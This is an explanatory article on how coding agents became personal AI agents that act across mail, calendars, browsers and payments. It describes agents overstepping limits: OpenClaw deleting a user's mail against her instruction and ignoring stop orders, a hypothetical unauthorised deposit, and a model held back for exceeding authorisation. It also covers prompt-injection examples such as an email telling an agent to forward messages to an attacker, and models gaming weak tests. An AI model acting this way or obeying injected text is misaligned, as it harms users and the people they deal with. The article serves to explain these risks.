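# From Coding Assistants to Personal AI Agents: How One System Came to Act Across a Person's Digital Life, and What That Does to Safety

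## What a coding agent is and what a personal agent adds

A personal AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks across one person's accounts. It reads mail and calendars, writes to people on the user's behalf, fills in forms, buys things and, in some products, makes phone calls. Large companies began selling such agents in 2026. Meta released Muse in September and OpenAI announced its "dots" less than a month later, as CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Anthropic opened a waitlist for Claude Duet in October, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), and Google has a rival agent, Gemini Spark. Meta claims Muse has more than 10 million users, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*.

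Personal agents get much of their technology from tools for writing software, so the easiest way to understand them is to start with an agent that edits code.

### Language models and the context window

A language model completes text. In an example from Simon Willison's *How coding agents work*, a model given "the cat sat on the" will almost certainly add "mat". Larger models can complete longer and more unusual text, such as a Python function when a programmer has typed only the first line. The model processes text as tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. In a chat, the surrounding software lays out the conversation as a script, and the model completes it by writing the next speech.

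The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software must resend the whole conversation each time the user adds a message. Michael Bolin, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, defines the context window in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) as the largest number of tokens a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. A long job can fill this window. Codex then *compacts* the conversation, replacing the full text with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. The model continues from the shorter version, without anything the compaction dropped.

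### The agent loop

A model on its own can only produce text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model requests them. In Willison's example, the instructions tell the model how to request a weather report. The model writes a request that names San Francisco, and the software recognises it, fetches the forecast and adds the forecast to the text for the model to use. This exchange is a tool call, and the software that supplies the instructions, runs the tools and returns the results is the harness. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the computing environment separately. Bolin uses the word for everything that drives the model, which is more convenient.

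In Bolin's example of how the parts work together, a programmer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the code to newcomers.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and finally the programmer's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and chooses an action. It asks for a command that prints the README.
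3. The harness runs the command on the programmer's machine.
4. The harness adds the request and its output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which can now see the file and choose again.

Steps two to four repeat, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message to the user without a tool call. Codex writes that it has added the diagram. The programmer replies that the diagram lacks the bike shed, and the loop starts again with the whole history attached.

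Willison estimates that a few dozen lines of code will produce a working loop, though a good one takes far more. The basic loop ends when the model stops asking for tools, whether or not the job is done, so its closing message may be a question instead of a result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 completed turns, or stretches of work, by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, with the reasons for stopping classified by Claude. When Claude Code stopped itself, it was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, clarifying a vague request in 13%, and seeking approval in 11%. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

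The loop also combines everything the model receives into one sequence of text, which matters well beyond programming. That sequence includes the maker's rules, the user's request, and whatever the tools return, whether a source file or a stranger's email. OpenAI's system labels items by role and ranks the roles, so that a developer's instruction carries more weight than a user's. The labels guide the model, but it still reads the lower-ranked items.

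### Four kinds of tool

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that "agent" has no agreed definition, and they loosely define it as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. For safety, it is more useful to ask what a given tool may read, what it may do, and when it stops.

| Kind | May read | May do | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Code that the programmer is working on | Suggest code for the programmer to accept or reject | After each suggestion |
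| Coding agent | A project's files, command output, test results | Edit files and run commands | When it reports back or asks a question |
| General agent | Folders and apps that the user opens to it for a job | Whatever a program or browser can do with them | When the job ends or it needs the user |
| Personal agent | Mail, calendar, messages, files and its own notes on the user, all on a standing basis | Write to people, book, buy, sometimes phone | At the end of a task, until a schedule or an event starts the next |

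The step from coding agent to general agent is fairly small, because a command that renames a source file can also rename a holiday photo. Willison, in *11 posts tagged “general-agents”*, calls Codex "a general agent harness disguised as a tool for programmers", and Android Authority reported that OpenAI's later product for office work, ChatGPT Work, has Codex built in. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), Anthropic's counterpart, Claude Cowork, launched with access to only one folder that the user gave it. It could turn screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses or organize a messy downloads folder.

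The rows of the table overlap because they describe ways of using a tool at least as much as the tools themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes how ChatGPT Work can use connected apps to repeat a task on a schedule or when an event occurs. A customer who connects a private mailbox and schedules a morning task therefore gets most of what a personal agent does without changing products.

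### What makes an agent personal

Three additions do most of the work: access to all of a person's data, conversation by voice or message, and operation without supervision.

The largest change is in access. Cowork works in a single folder, while a personal agent draws on emails, messages, contacts, documents, calendars and browsing activity, according to Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*. The companies want this broad access. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* quotes a senior OpenAI executive describing the goal as an agent that helps "across everything in your life". Users can limit what they share. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that a person can let Muse read mail without letting it send any, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that permissions can cover a single task, transaction or period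 of time. But an agent with less access does less. In Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*, Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president for AI products, says people "just have to get more and more comfortable" with giving Muse more access.

Users deal with a personal agent through conversation, which changes what they see of its work. Muse takes requests in its own app or in WhatsApp, and Claude Duet accepts typed or spoken ones. A programmer who doubts a coding agent can inspect the changed lines and run the tests. Anthropic's researchers point out that this makes software comparatively easy to check, and that law, medicine and finance may lack similar checks. In a messaging thread, the user mostly sees the agent's own account of what it did, though Meta does provide a full record of Muse's actions and plans that users can open.

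A personal agent can also start work without a prompt from its user. In Bolin's example, the loop begins when a programmer types something. A personal agent's harness can supply that first prompt itself, at seven in the morning or when an email arrives. The loop then runs the same way, but the user may be asleep. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that Duet can check its user's accounts every few hours and make contact only when something needs attention. Duet runs in the cloud, so it can work while the user's laptop is shut.

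### Moving a dental appointment

Suppose a user asks such an agent to move a dentist appointment to next week. The agent searches the user's mailbox for the clinic's confirmation and finds the appointment time and phone number in it. It checks the calendar for free hours, then phones the clinic and agrees on a new time. The clinic asks for a deposit, which the agent pays. It then updates the calendar entry, looks up the user's sister, who had offered to drive, and sends her the new time.

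The errand is hypothetical, but by late 2026 each part of it existed. Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you* describes how Muse finds a business's number, chooses which details to pass on, works through the recorded menus and waits on hold. The feature is for paying subscribers and for calls to US businesses, and many of those businesses hang up on it. One Meta employee's Muse spent 15 minutes on the phone with a Volvo dealership to ask about the next free appointment. To pay for things, Muse can use a digital wallet that generates a single-use card number. The Indian Express describes Duet, a rival product, as less suited to personal tasks such as reservations.

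The agent has touched the mailbox, the calendar, the contact list, a phone service, a payment wallet and a messaging account. It made eight tool calls, if the phone conversation counts as one. Four of them only read or looked something up, and the user can reverse the calendar edit in seconds. The other three are different:

- **The phone call.** The clinic may give the old slot to another patient at once, and the receptionist has already heard whatever the agent chose to say about the user.
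- **The deposit.** It comes back only if the clinic agrees to return it.
- **The message to the sister.** She has read it and perhaps rearranged her day.

Anthropic's researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls made by software belonging to the company's business customers and judged only 0.8% irreversible. The three-in-eight count comes from an invented errand and is not an estimate, but the contrast is still a reason to be wary of applying the lower figure to personal agents. Software engineering supplied nearly half of Anthropic's sample, long coding jobs with many small edits weigh heavily in it, and Claude did the classifying. An errand that involves other people consists largely of telling them things and paying them, which an agent can't reverse with an undo command.

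The makers of these agents have built in checks before sensitive steps. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Anthropic designed Duet to ask before it sends a message, pays, signs or deletes, and it bars Duet from moving money between accounts even when the user consents. Approval works less well for phone calls, because the user can approve the call but can hardly approve every sentence the agent says.

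### Three sources of harm

Suppose the agent pays the dental deposit to the wrong recipient. This could happen in three ways, and the user would lose the same sum in each. The agent may have made an error, such as misreading the clinic's payment details. An outsider may have steered it by posing as the clinic and emailing the user "updated" details for the agent to find. Or the clinic may have had no free time next week, and the agent, without authorisation, paid a deposit to another clinic that the user had never mentioned.

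An agent can do harm by mistake, without an attacker and without pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, which Willison reproduces, this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, her instruction dropped out of the text, and the agent began deleting mail. She sent three orders to stop from her phone, but they had no effect, so she ran to the computer. Compaction explains the initial error, but it doesn't obviously explain why her later orders failed.

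An outsider can steer an agent without the user's password by putting instructions in something the agent will read. This technique, called prompt injection, is possible because the loop mixes the user's words with text from other people. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing instructions to forward the last ten messages to an attacker's address.

Anthropic's account of the new risks in agents names misread intentions and prompt injection. Unauthorised action is a separate risk, because an agent can understand the request, face no attacker, and still do more than anyone allowed. In September 2026, according to CBS News, an OpenAI safety executive said the company was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen a little short of its standard for "staying within scope and authorization". The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, played this down as a slightly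 worse result on a few tests. Either way, OpenAI was treating the tendency to exceed authorisation as something to measure separately from whether the model does its tasks correctly.

The three causes need different fixes. Reading payment details more accurately would prevent the misdirected deposit, but it wouldn't help when the agent correctly reads a forged email. An approval request could stop the payment in all three cases if it names the recipient and the user remembers which clinic should be paid.

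## How coding agents became general assistants

In 2021 GitHub previewed Copilot, the first widely used AI coding tool. It suggested the next few lines of a program, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them or kept typing. Five years later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all offering agents that could handle a person's mail. The companies planned some of this shift, but many users had already started giving programming tools jobs unrelated to programming.

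### From finishing lines to drafting tax returns

In 2023 a startup called Cursor released a tool that made code faster and easier to write, and it did much to start what the Greek newspaper To Vima calls the coding wars. Cursor's users still steered the work closely, which Claude Code made less necessary. Boris Cherny began Claude Code as a side project after he joined Anthropic in the fall of 2024, and the company released it early in 2025. OpenAI's Codex followed that April, at first only for people who worked at the command line, a window where users type instructions to the computer.

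Claude Code took off just before Thanksgiving 2025, when Anthropic released a stronger model, and in December it spread beyond software engineers. Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding* describes what a writer with no coding experience did with it in two weeks. Claude Code drafted a tax filing from bank statements and invoices, and the writer found no mistakes. To book theatre tickets, it checked the writer's calendar, browsed the theatre's website and picked a date that suited both. It also built a website and several small tools that the writer expected to save the office half a day of work each week. These results come from one enthusiast, who both set the tasks and judged the results.

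OpenClaw came from outside the large companies. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and changed the name in January 2026 after Anthropic objected that it was too close to Claude. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, works with models from several companies, and takes orders through ordinary messaging apps. Its early users had most of a personal agent ten months before Meta sold one, provided they could install it and were willing to secure it themselves. (Its security record comes later, with prompt injection.)

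Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its own version for non-programmers, on 12 January 2026. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, found that it differed little from Claude Code apart from a less intimidating interface and a preconfigured sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files the agent can reach. He asked it to find blog drafts from the past three months that he hadn't published. It listed the recently changed files with a standard command, found 46 drafts, ran 44 searches of his site to see which had appeared, and suggested three to finish.

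Over the rest of the year the launches came quickly.

| 2026 | Product | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | Claude Code for non-programmers, at first only on plans costing $100 a month or more |
| April | Codex update (OpenAI) | Control of other apps on the computer, memory and plugins |
| May | Gemini Spark (Google) | A personal agent for paying subscribers |
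| 9 July | ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | Codex inside ChatGPT, for office work and scheduled jobs |
| 8 September | Muse (Meta) | A consumer agent in a chat thread, with a free tier |
| 29 September | dots (OpenAI) | "Always-on" agents, mainly for professionals |
| October | Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Morning briefings and regular checks of the user's accounts, for a waitlist of subscribers |
| 17 November | Tasks in Gemini (Google) | Spark under a new name, free in six countries |

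The general assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic still include parts of the companies' coding tools. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, it merged the Codex app with the ChatGPT app. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models*, people who had Codex installed could update it to the new ChatGPT, and the old chatbot app became "ChatGPT Classic". The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's Duet uses the same classifier as Claude Code to approve many of its actions.

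Google started from its own apps and the browser. Android Authority's *Google debuts Gemini Agent* (2025) describes an experimental agent from November 2025 that worked directly in Gmail and Google Drive, and otherwise scrolled and clicked in a browser window. Spark followed in May. Woodward (2026) announced the free version, Tasks, in *Put Gemini to work for you*. In the United States, Tasks can also phone businesses to compare prices and pay through Google Pay, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*. Meta's Muse also relies on a browser, which runs on a separate virtual machine for each user in Meta's cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic closely fit the pattern of a coding tool growing into an assistant. There is less public evidence of this pattern at Google and Meta, although their agents also run a model in a loop on a computer of its own.

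The companies had a financial reason to move beyond programmers. Anthropic said in February that Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist quoted in To Vima, said agents could bring in more than chatbots because they use more of the computing power that the companies sell. He holds one conversation at a time with a chatbot, but can run 15 to 50 at once in a tool like Cowork.

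### The older line: Siri and Alexa

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon launched Alexa with its Echo speaker in 2014. Both took spoken requests and could use some of a user's data, such as contacts and calendar entries. Yet after a decade people still used them mainly to set timers, play music, check the weather and control lights.

Early voice assistants turned speech into text and then matched the text to an *intent*, an action that engineers had programmed in advance. "Set a timer for ten minutes" matched a timer intent with one blank to fill, the duration. The assistant filled in the blank and ran the code for timers. If no intent matched, the assistant could only apologise or search the web, however simple the request. It could not find the dentist's number in an old email and text it to the user's sister unless engineers had foreseen that combination.

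Apple and Amazon tried to expand what their voice assistants could do by opening them to other companies, but a programmer still had to build each new ability. From 2016 Apple let outside apps connect to Siri, but only for a few kinds of task, including messages, payments and ride booking. Amazon let other companies build Alexa "skills", and thousands appeared, but users often had to remember a skill's name and the right way to ask for it.

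A language model with tools doesn't need a predefined intent for each task. It can search mail, read a message and send a text, and it works out which of these to do and in what order. The old design had one advantage. Engineers could list everything the assistant was able to do, and setting a timer never deleted anyone's mail, but no one can write such a list for an agent with a command line.

Both companies have since rebuilt their assistants around language models. Amazon announced Alexa+ in 2025, and Apple describes its redesigned Siri as "a profoundly more capable and personal assistant".

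### Why skill at coding carried over

Coding agents could take on other work partly because they can use the command line. Most of what people keep on a computer is in files, and a command can find, read, rename, convert or delete any file its user is allowed to access. Commands can also start programs and exchange data with online services.

Websites are harder to use this way because they are built for people who look at a page and click. The Transformer writer therefore combined Claude Code with a browser extension, which the theatre booking required. With both a command line and a browser, an agent can at least attempt most things that a person does at a desk.

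A coding agent can also write tools that it lacks. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) describes Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor who had to keep assignments, calendars and announcements up to date in his university's course software. Codex helps him generate scripts that make the updates, which he estimates saves him four to five hours a week. OpenAI chose this example, so it may not be typical, but it illustrates a difference from Siri, whose users had to wait for Apple to add features. Among the people OpenAI classes as knowledge workers, who work with information but aren't developers, 46% use Codex to write code in a given week. Many of them may be using the code to produce something else, such as a report.

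The remaining reason concerns training. Developers can improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Code suits this method because a computer can do the marking:

1. The developers give the model a faulty program, along with tests that a repaired version should pass.
2. The model makes many attempts, reading files, editing them and running commands.
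3. The computer runs the tests on each attempt.
4. The training process adjusts the model so that the steps in passing attempts become more likely.

Automated tests can grade a model's attempts at a coding task without a human reading them, so developers can run a great many. The grades are only as good as the tests, and a model can learn to pass a bad test without fixing anything. Even so, the training signal is far clearer and easier to obtain than it is for, say, a letter of condolence. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) suggests similar reasons for software's early lead: the work is digital, its results can be verified, and it splits into many smaller tasks.

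Training on code rewards habits that should help with other work. An agent that looks at a file before editing it, reads error messages and tries another approach when one fails will also do better with an expense spreadsheet. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement in everyday tasks comes from training on code, because companies also trained newer models on other material and gave them better tools. Usage figures can't separate these causes. A proper test would compare models that differed only in how much coding practice they'd had.

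### Tasks where the argument fails

A writer for Transformer suggests judging whether Claude Code can do a job by asking "can this be done digitally?" An agent can usually attempt a task that passes this test, but the test is a poor predictor of how well the agent will do it.

TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free* reports several successes on everyday errands. Tasks found a garage that could change the oil and rotate the tyres in one visit, suggested free times in the reporter's calendar, and made the booking once the reporter approved. It also found the order email for a sweater, worked out that the purchase still qualified for a refund, and filled in the return form, which the reporter decided not to submit. Each job involved facts the agent could check, such as whether an hour was free or a return period had ended.

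Tasks that depend on **taste** often lack such facts. One of the three drafts that Cowork picked out for Willison was a set of upgrade instructions that he had already published elsewhere and never intended for his blog. The agent could measure the draft's length and judge whether it looked complete, but the file didn't record what Willison wanted to do with it. The Transformer writer's holiday plan avoided this problem by using restaurants from a favourite influencer. Anthropic concedes that Duet may misjudge what is urgent. Remembering a user's past choices might help, but preferences can change, and some appear only when the user sees a bad suggestion.

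Negotiation involves another person with their own interests. An agent can send a landlord an offer as easily as it can edit a file, but it can't test afterwards whether the landlord would have accepted less, or restart the negotiation and try a different offer. Developers can train the agent against other models, but it then learns to bargain with models, which may not bluff, take offence or walk away as people do.

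**Some websites refuse agents**, however capable they are. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. The Indian Express reports that an e-commerce giant, apparently Amazon, blocked Muse from its shopping site soon after launch, citing privacy and security risks. A better model might get past some of these blocks, but that would make matters worse, because the agent would be breaking the site's rules in its user's name.

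Agents can still do a lot of useful work despite these limits. The writer at Transformer compares Claude Code to "someone smart on their first day of work". The comparison fits, because a clever newcomer can find the files and fill in the forms but doesn't yet know what the boss likes or which suppliers are easily offended.

### How many people use them

The most detailed figures on agent use come from OpenAI and cover Codex, its own product. OpenAI reported more than 2 million weekly users in March 2026 and more than 5 million on 2 June. By then, about 20% were knowledge workers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The company put personal users at a little over 5%, which would be at least 250,000 people.

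The study by Johnston and colleagues appeared later in June. All six authors are affiliated with OpenAI, including two who hold university posts and worked on the study as paid contractors. The team used AI classifiers to label requests so that no researcher had to read users' messages. To separate developers from others, they gave each user the label that fitted most of their recent requests. In a small check on employees, the labels matched job titles for more than 90% of engineers and more than 90% of sales staff.

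OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex had risen 137-fold on individual accounts, 189-fold on organisations' accounts and 12-fold among OpenAI's own workers since August 2025. The estimates come from a 3% sample of users, and the growth starts from a very low base. Wider access explains some of the rise, because OpenAI released desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts during the same period. The researchers labelled users as developers or non-developers by their activity in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. If they applied those labels to earlier months as well, the starting count would omit anyone who had stopped using Codex before those 30 days, which would exaggerate the growth.

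The share of people using Codex is a better guide to how common agents have become. Johnston and colleagues looked at everyone active on either ChatGPT or Codex during the 28 days before 11 June:

| Accounts | Used Codex at all | Share of output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | Almost all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ so much because a few people use Codex heavily, and an agent generates far more text than a chat does. Even within organisations, the average legal worker produced 1.9% of their tokens with Codex, compared with 26.8% for the average engineer. OpenAI's own lawyers and recruiters switched almost entirely to Codex in the spring of 2026, but they had unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who built the product.

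Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long users' requests would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026, and the share who sent at least one of eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A small model, gpt-5-mini, estimated these times for 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The researchers checked its estimates against 1,000 competitive programming problems and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. This is reasonable evidence that the model can tell short programming tasks from long ones, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for other kinds of task, such as a mortgage application. OpenAI calls the time thresholds directional rather than exact.

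Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reports the hours as estimates of how much human work people's requests would save, but the researchers didn't measure whether Codex finished the jobs or how long users spent checking them. A person who sends more requests also has more chances to cross a threshold at least once.

These numbers can vary a good deal with the definitions used. OpenAI reported on 2 June that roughly half of users had more than one Codex task running at some point in the day. Johnston and colleagues counted only tasks in separate threads that overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and found that about 36% of individual users and 33% of organisational users had such tasks at least once in a week.

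Sensor Tower, an outside firm that tracks apps, estimates that Muse was downloaded 10.9 million times between 8 September and 20 October, including 10.2 million times in the United States. According to Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026), the firm uses statistical models and samples of activity, and estimates use separately from downloads. It estimates that 2.5 million people used the app on 16 October. Meta claims far more users, 10 million, but the two figures could both be right because Meta's may include people who don't use Muse every day. Muse also runs inside WhatsApp, and The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews* points out that downloads of the separate app don't capture those users.

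Many people who downloaded Muse soon stopped using it, though a smaller share than for rival apps. UA.News' *Meta’s Muse reached 10.2 million downloads in the US in 40 days* cites Sensor Tower's estimate that 23% of US users were still using it after 14 days, compared with an average of 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The download count partly reflects advertising, since Meta spent 39% of its October advertising money on Muse.

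Comparisons with ChatGPT's debut also need care, because its phone app launched only on Apple devices. Apptopia, another tracking firm, estimated that Muse had 1.8 million Apple downloads in the United States and Canada in its first 12 days, compared with 1.3 million for ChatGPT over the same period after its own launch, according to Dnews' *Η Meta απειλεί την πρωτοκαθεδρία του ChatGPT*.

Google can reach more people than either company just by adding a mode to Gemini. After the release in six countries, it made Tasks free in 190 countries and territories, though not in the European Economic Area, Britain or Switzerland, according to The Geek's *Google сделала ИИ-агента Gemini бесплатным в 190 странах. Но не в России*. This availability doesn't show how many people use Tasks.

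### The protections that stayed behind

Programmers could give early agents a lot of freedom because software teams had spent decades building ways to catch and undo mistakes. Most of these safeguards were meant for human colleagues, but they also apply to coding agents. Personal agents mostly operate without them.

Automated tests run a program and check whether it still behaves as it should. If an agent breaks the login page, a test can fail within seconds, and the agent can read the failure and try again. An email to a landlord has no equivalent test. The agent can check that the message was sent, but not that its tone was right or that it left out details the tenant wanted to keep private.

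**Version control** records every saved state of a project, so a programmer can see which lines changed and restore the old ones. Some personal services have a weaker form of this, such as a folder for deleted mail or the edit history of a shared document. Payments and sent messages have nothing similar. Even in software, version control protects only the files it records, so it can't restore a customer database that nobody backed up.

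A coding agent also normally has **a bounded project**, the folder that holds the code. Cowork kept this boundary by asking users to choose folders, and strengthened it by putting the files inside a virtual machine, as Willison found when he investigated. A personal agent needs a much wider boundary because it works across the user's mailbox, calendar and wallet.

Coding agents also have **a skilled supervisor**, the programmer who can check the changed code. Anthropic advised Cowork users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection", and Willison objected that this is unfair to ask of people who don't program. His own practice suggests that expertise isn't complete protection, since an expert who has stopped looking may catch less than a cautious beginner. He admits that he habitually runs Claude Code with its permission checks switched off, and notes that Cowork's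 default sandbox makes it safer in that respect than his own setup.

Finally, most mistakes in unfinished software affect few outsiders. A team can work on broken code for a week, and customers won't notice until someone releases it. But in the dental errand, the receptionist and the sister hadn't chosen to deal with an agent and couldn't inspect what it was doing.

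## How a personal agent reaches accounts and works unattended

A personal agent runs the same loop as a coding agent, but its tools have to reach accounts at other companies, often while the user is doing something else. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, gives an example that involves most of the mechanisms needed for this. A dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

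### A refund, from trigger to submitted form

OpenAI doesn't list the steps. Its other descriptions of dots suggest roughly this sequence, if the receipt and an advertisement with the lower price both arrived by email:

1. The harness starts a session of background research. The user hasn't asked for anything, and the dot has only tools that read.
2. The dot searches the mailbox through a connector and finds the receipt and the advertisement.
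3. It messages the user, who tells it to go ahead.
4. The dot now has its full set of tools. It asks to open the store's website in a browser that runs on OpenAI's computers, and reads the price-match policy there.
5. The refund form is behind a login. The user picks the saved login in a password manager, checks the site's address and approves, and software outside the model fills in the password.
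6. The dot completes the form and submits it. The user can read each step afterwards in a list of the dot's activity.

The user approved a website, a login and a refund. The mail search needed no new approval because the user had already connected the mailbox, perhaps months before and for another purpose.

### Three ways into an account

A connector uses a service's API, the interface that the service offers to other programs. Many connectors rely on OAuth, a standard for granting access to an account without sharing its password. The user signs in on the service's own page, which lists the permissions that the agent's software is requesting. If the user consents, the service issues an access token, a string of characters that the software attaches to every later request. The service checks the token each time and refuses any request that the granted permissions don't cover. The user can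 withdraw consent later without changing the password. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* names OAuth permissions as the basis for connecting ChatGPT to business customers' apps, such as Google Drive and Outlook.

A connector identifies the agent to the mail service as software and shows which company registered it. The service can then log the agent's requests separately, slow them down, or block the agent for all its users at once. The service also decides how finely the user can divide access. A typical mail service has one permission for reading and another for sending, but none for reading only the messages from the user's dentist.

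Agent makers also add narrower limits of their own. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Custom Rules let a user choose which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. These rules depend on OpenAI's software applying them correctly, whereas the mail service itself blocks actions the agent lacks permission to take. An instruction typed into the chat is weaker than either. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests telling a dot to keep personal details private, but warns that this isn't the same as restricting its access.

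The makers advertise connectors to thousands of apps. Dots can reach more than 4,000, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, and Duet more than 6,000, according to The Standard's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. A user's exposure depends on the few they connect. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, says the company worked with each provider on the first connectors and wrote detailed instructions for using them. Muse can also use the skills of a coding agent to write its own connector for any other service that has an API or accepts typed commands. Presumably the provider of that service never checks the connector.

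Many websites offer no connector. For these sites, Duet uses a browser in the cloud, according to ETV Bharat, and dots and Muse have browsers too. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request as proof of the login. Whatever controls the browser can then act as the user.

An agent's requests to a site look like those of an ordinary customer. The site's operator may suspect an agent from the data-centre address or the timing of the clicks, but cannot reliably identify one unless the agent's maker labels it. The maker does not need the site's cooperation to give an agent this access, which helps explain why shops and booking services have resorted to blocking agents.

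Browser access is also hard to limit to one part of an account. A shop's cookie gives access to the order history, the saved addresses and the checkout. Users can at least control which sites the agent visits. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security site's guide to OpenAI's help pages, describes a setting that makes a dot ask before it opens each new site. It also describes a setting that always allows new sites, which OpenAI advises against. Only the agent's maker or the site itself can limit what the agent does within a site. OpenAI makes the user take over for the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money.

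An agent can also operate the user's own device. The software captures an image of the screen, and the model chooses where to click or what to type. The software carries out that action and sends the model a new image. Dots can work this way on a PC the user has linked, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. A bank's website then has very little to distinguish the agent from its owner, because the requests come from the customer's usual computer and internet address, with the usual login.

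Limits on device control are the coarsest. An operating system may ask only once whether a program can view the screen and use the keyboard. If the user agrees, the agent can reach whatever is open, including private chats and an unlocked password manager. A separate computer account with only the files for the job would narrow the agent's access, but the user has to set it up.

When a connector exists, it is usually the safest of these routes. Using the browser or the desktop is tempting because it works with almost everything, including services whose operators never agreed to agent access.

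### Passwords and cards that the model never receives

In July 2025, OpenAI's earlier agent for ChatGPT asked the user to log in when a page required it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). This works only if the user is there. An agent that works overnight needs stored logins. Pasting passwords into the conversation is a bad way to supply them, because anything in the model's context can end up in its output, in a log or, if an outsider steers the agent, in an email to a stranger.

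The makers therefore keep passwords in a vault, an encrypted store controlled by separate software. When the model requests a login to a site, this software enters the password directly into the login form, and the model receives only the page that follows. A similar method works for connectors. The agent's request contains a meaningless placeholder for the access token, and a program outside the agent's reach replaces the placeholder with the real token as the request leaves.

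Sheasha writes that Muse's harness doesn't see real credentials either. The harness and the programs that Muse runs share an enclosed part of the virtual machine, while the services that handle secrets run outside it. An agent that writes code could otherwise read passwords left in an accessible file, even if a vault hid them from the model. Anthropic similarly promises that Duet never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*. Tokens need the same care as passwords because a thief who copies one can often use the account without logging in.

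For dots, the login can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, the one on the user's phone, or a connected vault in 1Password, a commercial password manager. OpenAI says the model isn't shown a 1Password login or a password that the user types into a special form. Xcelcor notes that this doesn't cover a password pasted into the chat or left in a document. Xcelcor compared its advice with OpenAI's help pages but didn't test it on an account.

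As a further precaution, Muse can pay with single-use card numbers from Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. The shop charges the temporary number, and Link collects the money from the user's real card. If the shop later leaks the number, a thief can't spend with it. Meta says Link also covers lost or damaged Muse purchases for free and guarantees returns on eligible ones.

These methods all protect the secret, but they do little to control what the agent does once it is inside the account. After the user approves a login, a dot stays signed in until the session expires, without needing approval for each visit. If a user lets a dot into the television store for a refund, it may still be logged in there the next week while working on something else. The user can sign it out by clearing the cloud browser's cookies, but has to remember to do so.

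A disposable card number has the same weakness, since it prevents a second charge but not a first charge for the wrong television. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet require the user's approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, but Tom's Guide points out that a dot can also make approved purchases with a card already saved on a merchant's site. Hiding the card number from the model then gives almost no protection, because the agent can pay through the login without seeing the number.

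Some makers respond by ruling out certain actions. Mint's *Meet Claude Duet* reports that Duet can't trade securities, even with the user's approval. Duet also can't make transfers between accounts. Other makers rely more on approval requests, which have their own problems.

### Starting without a request

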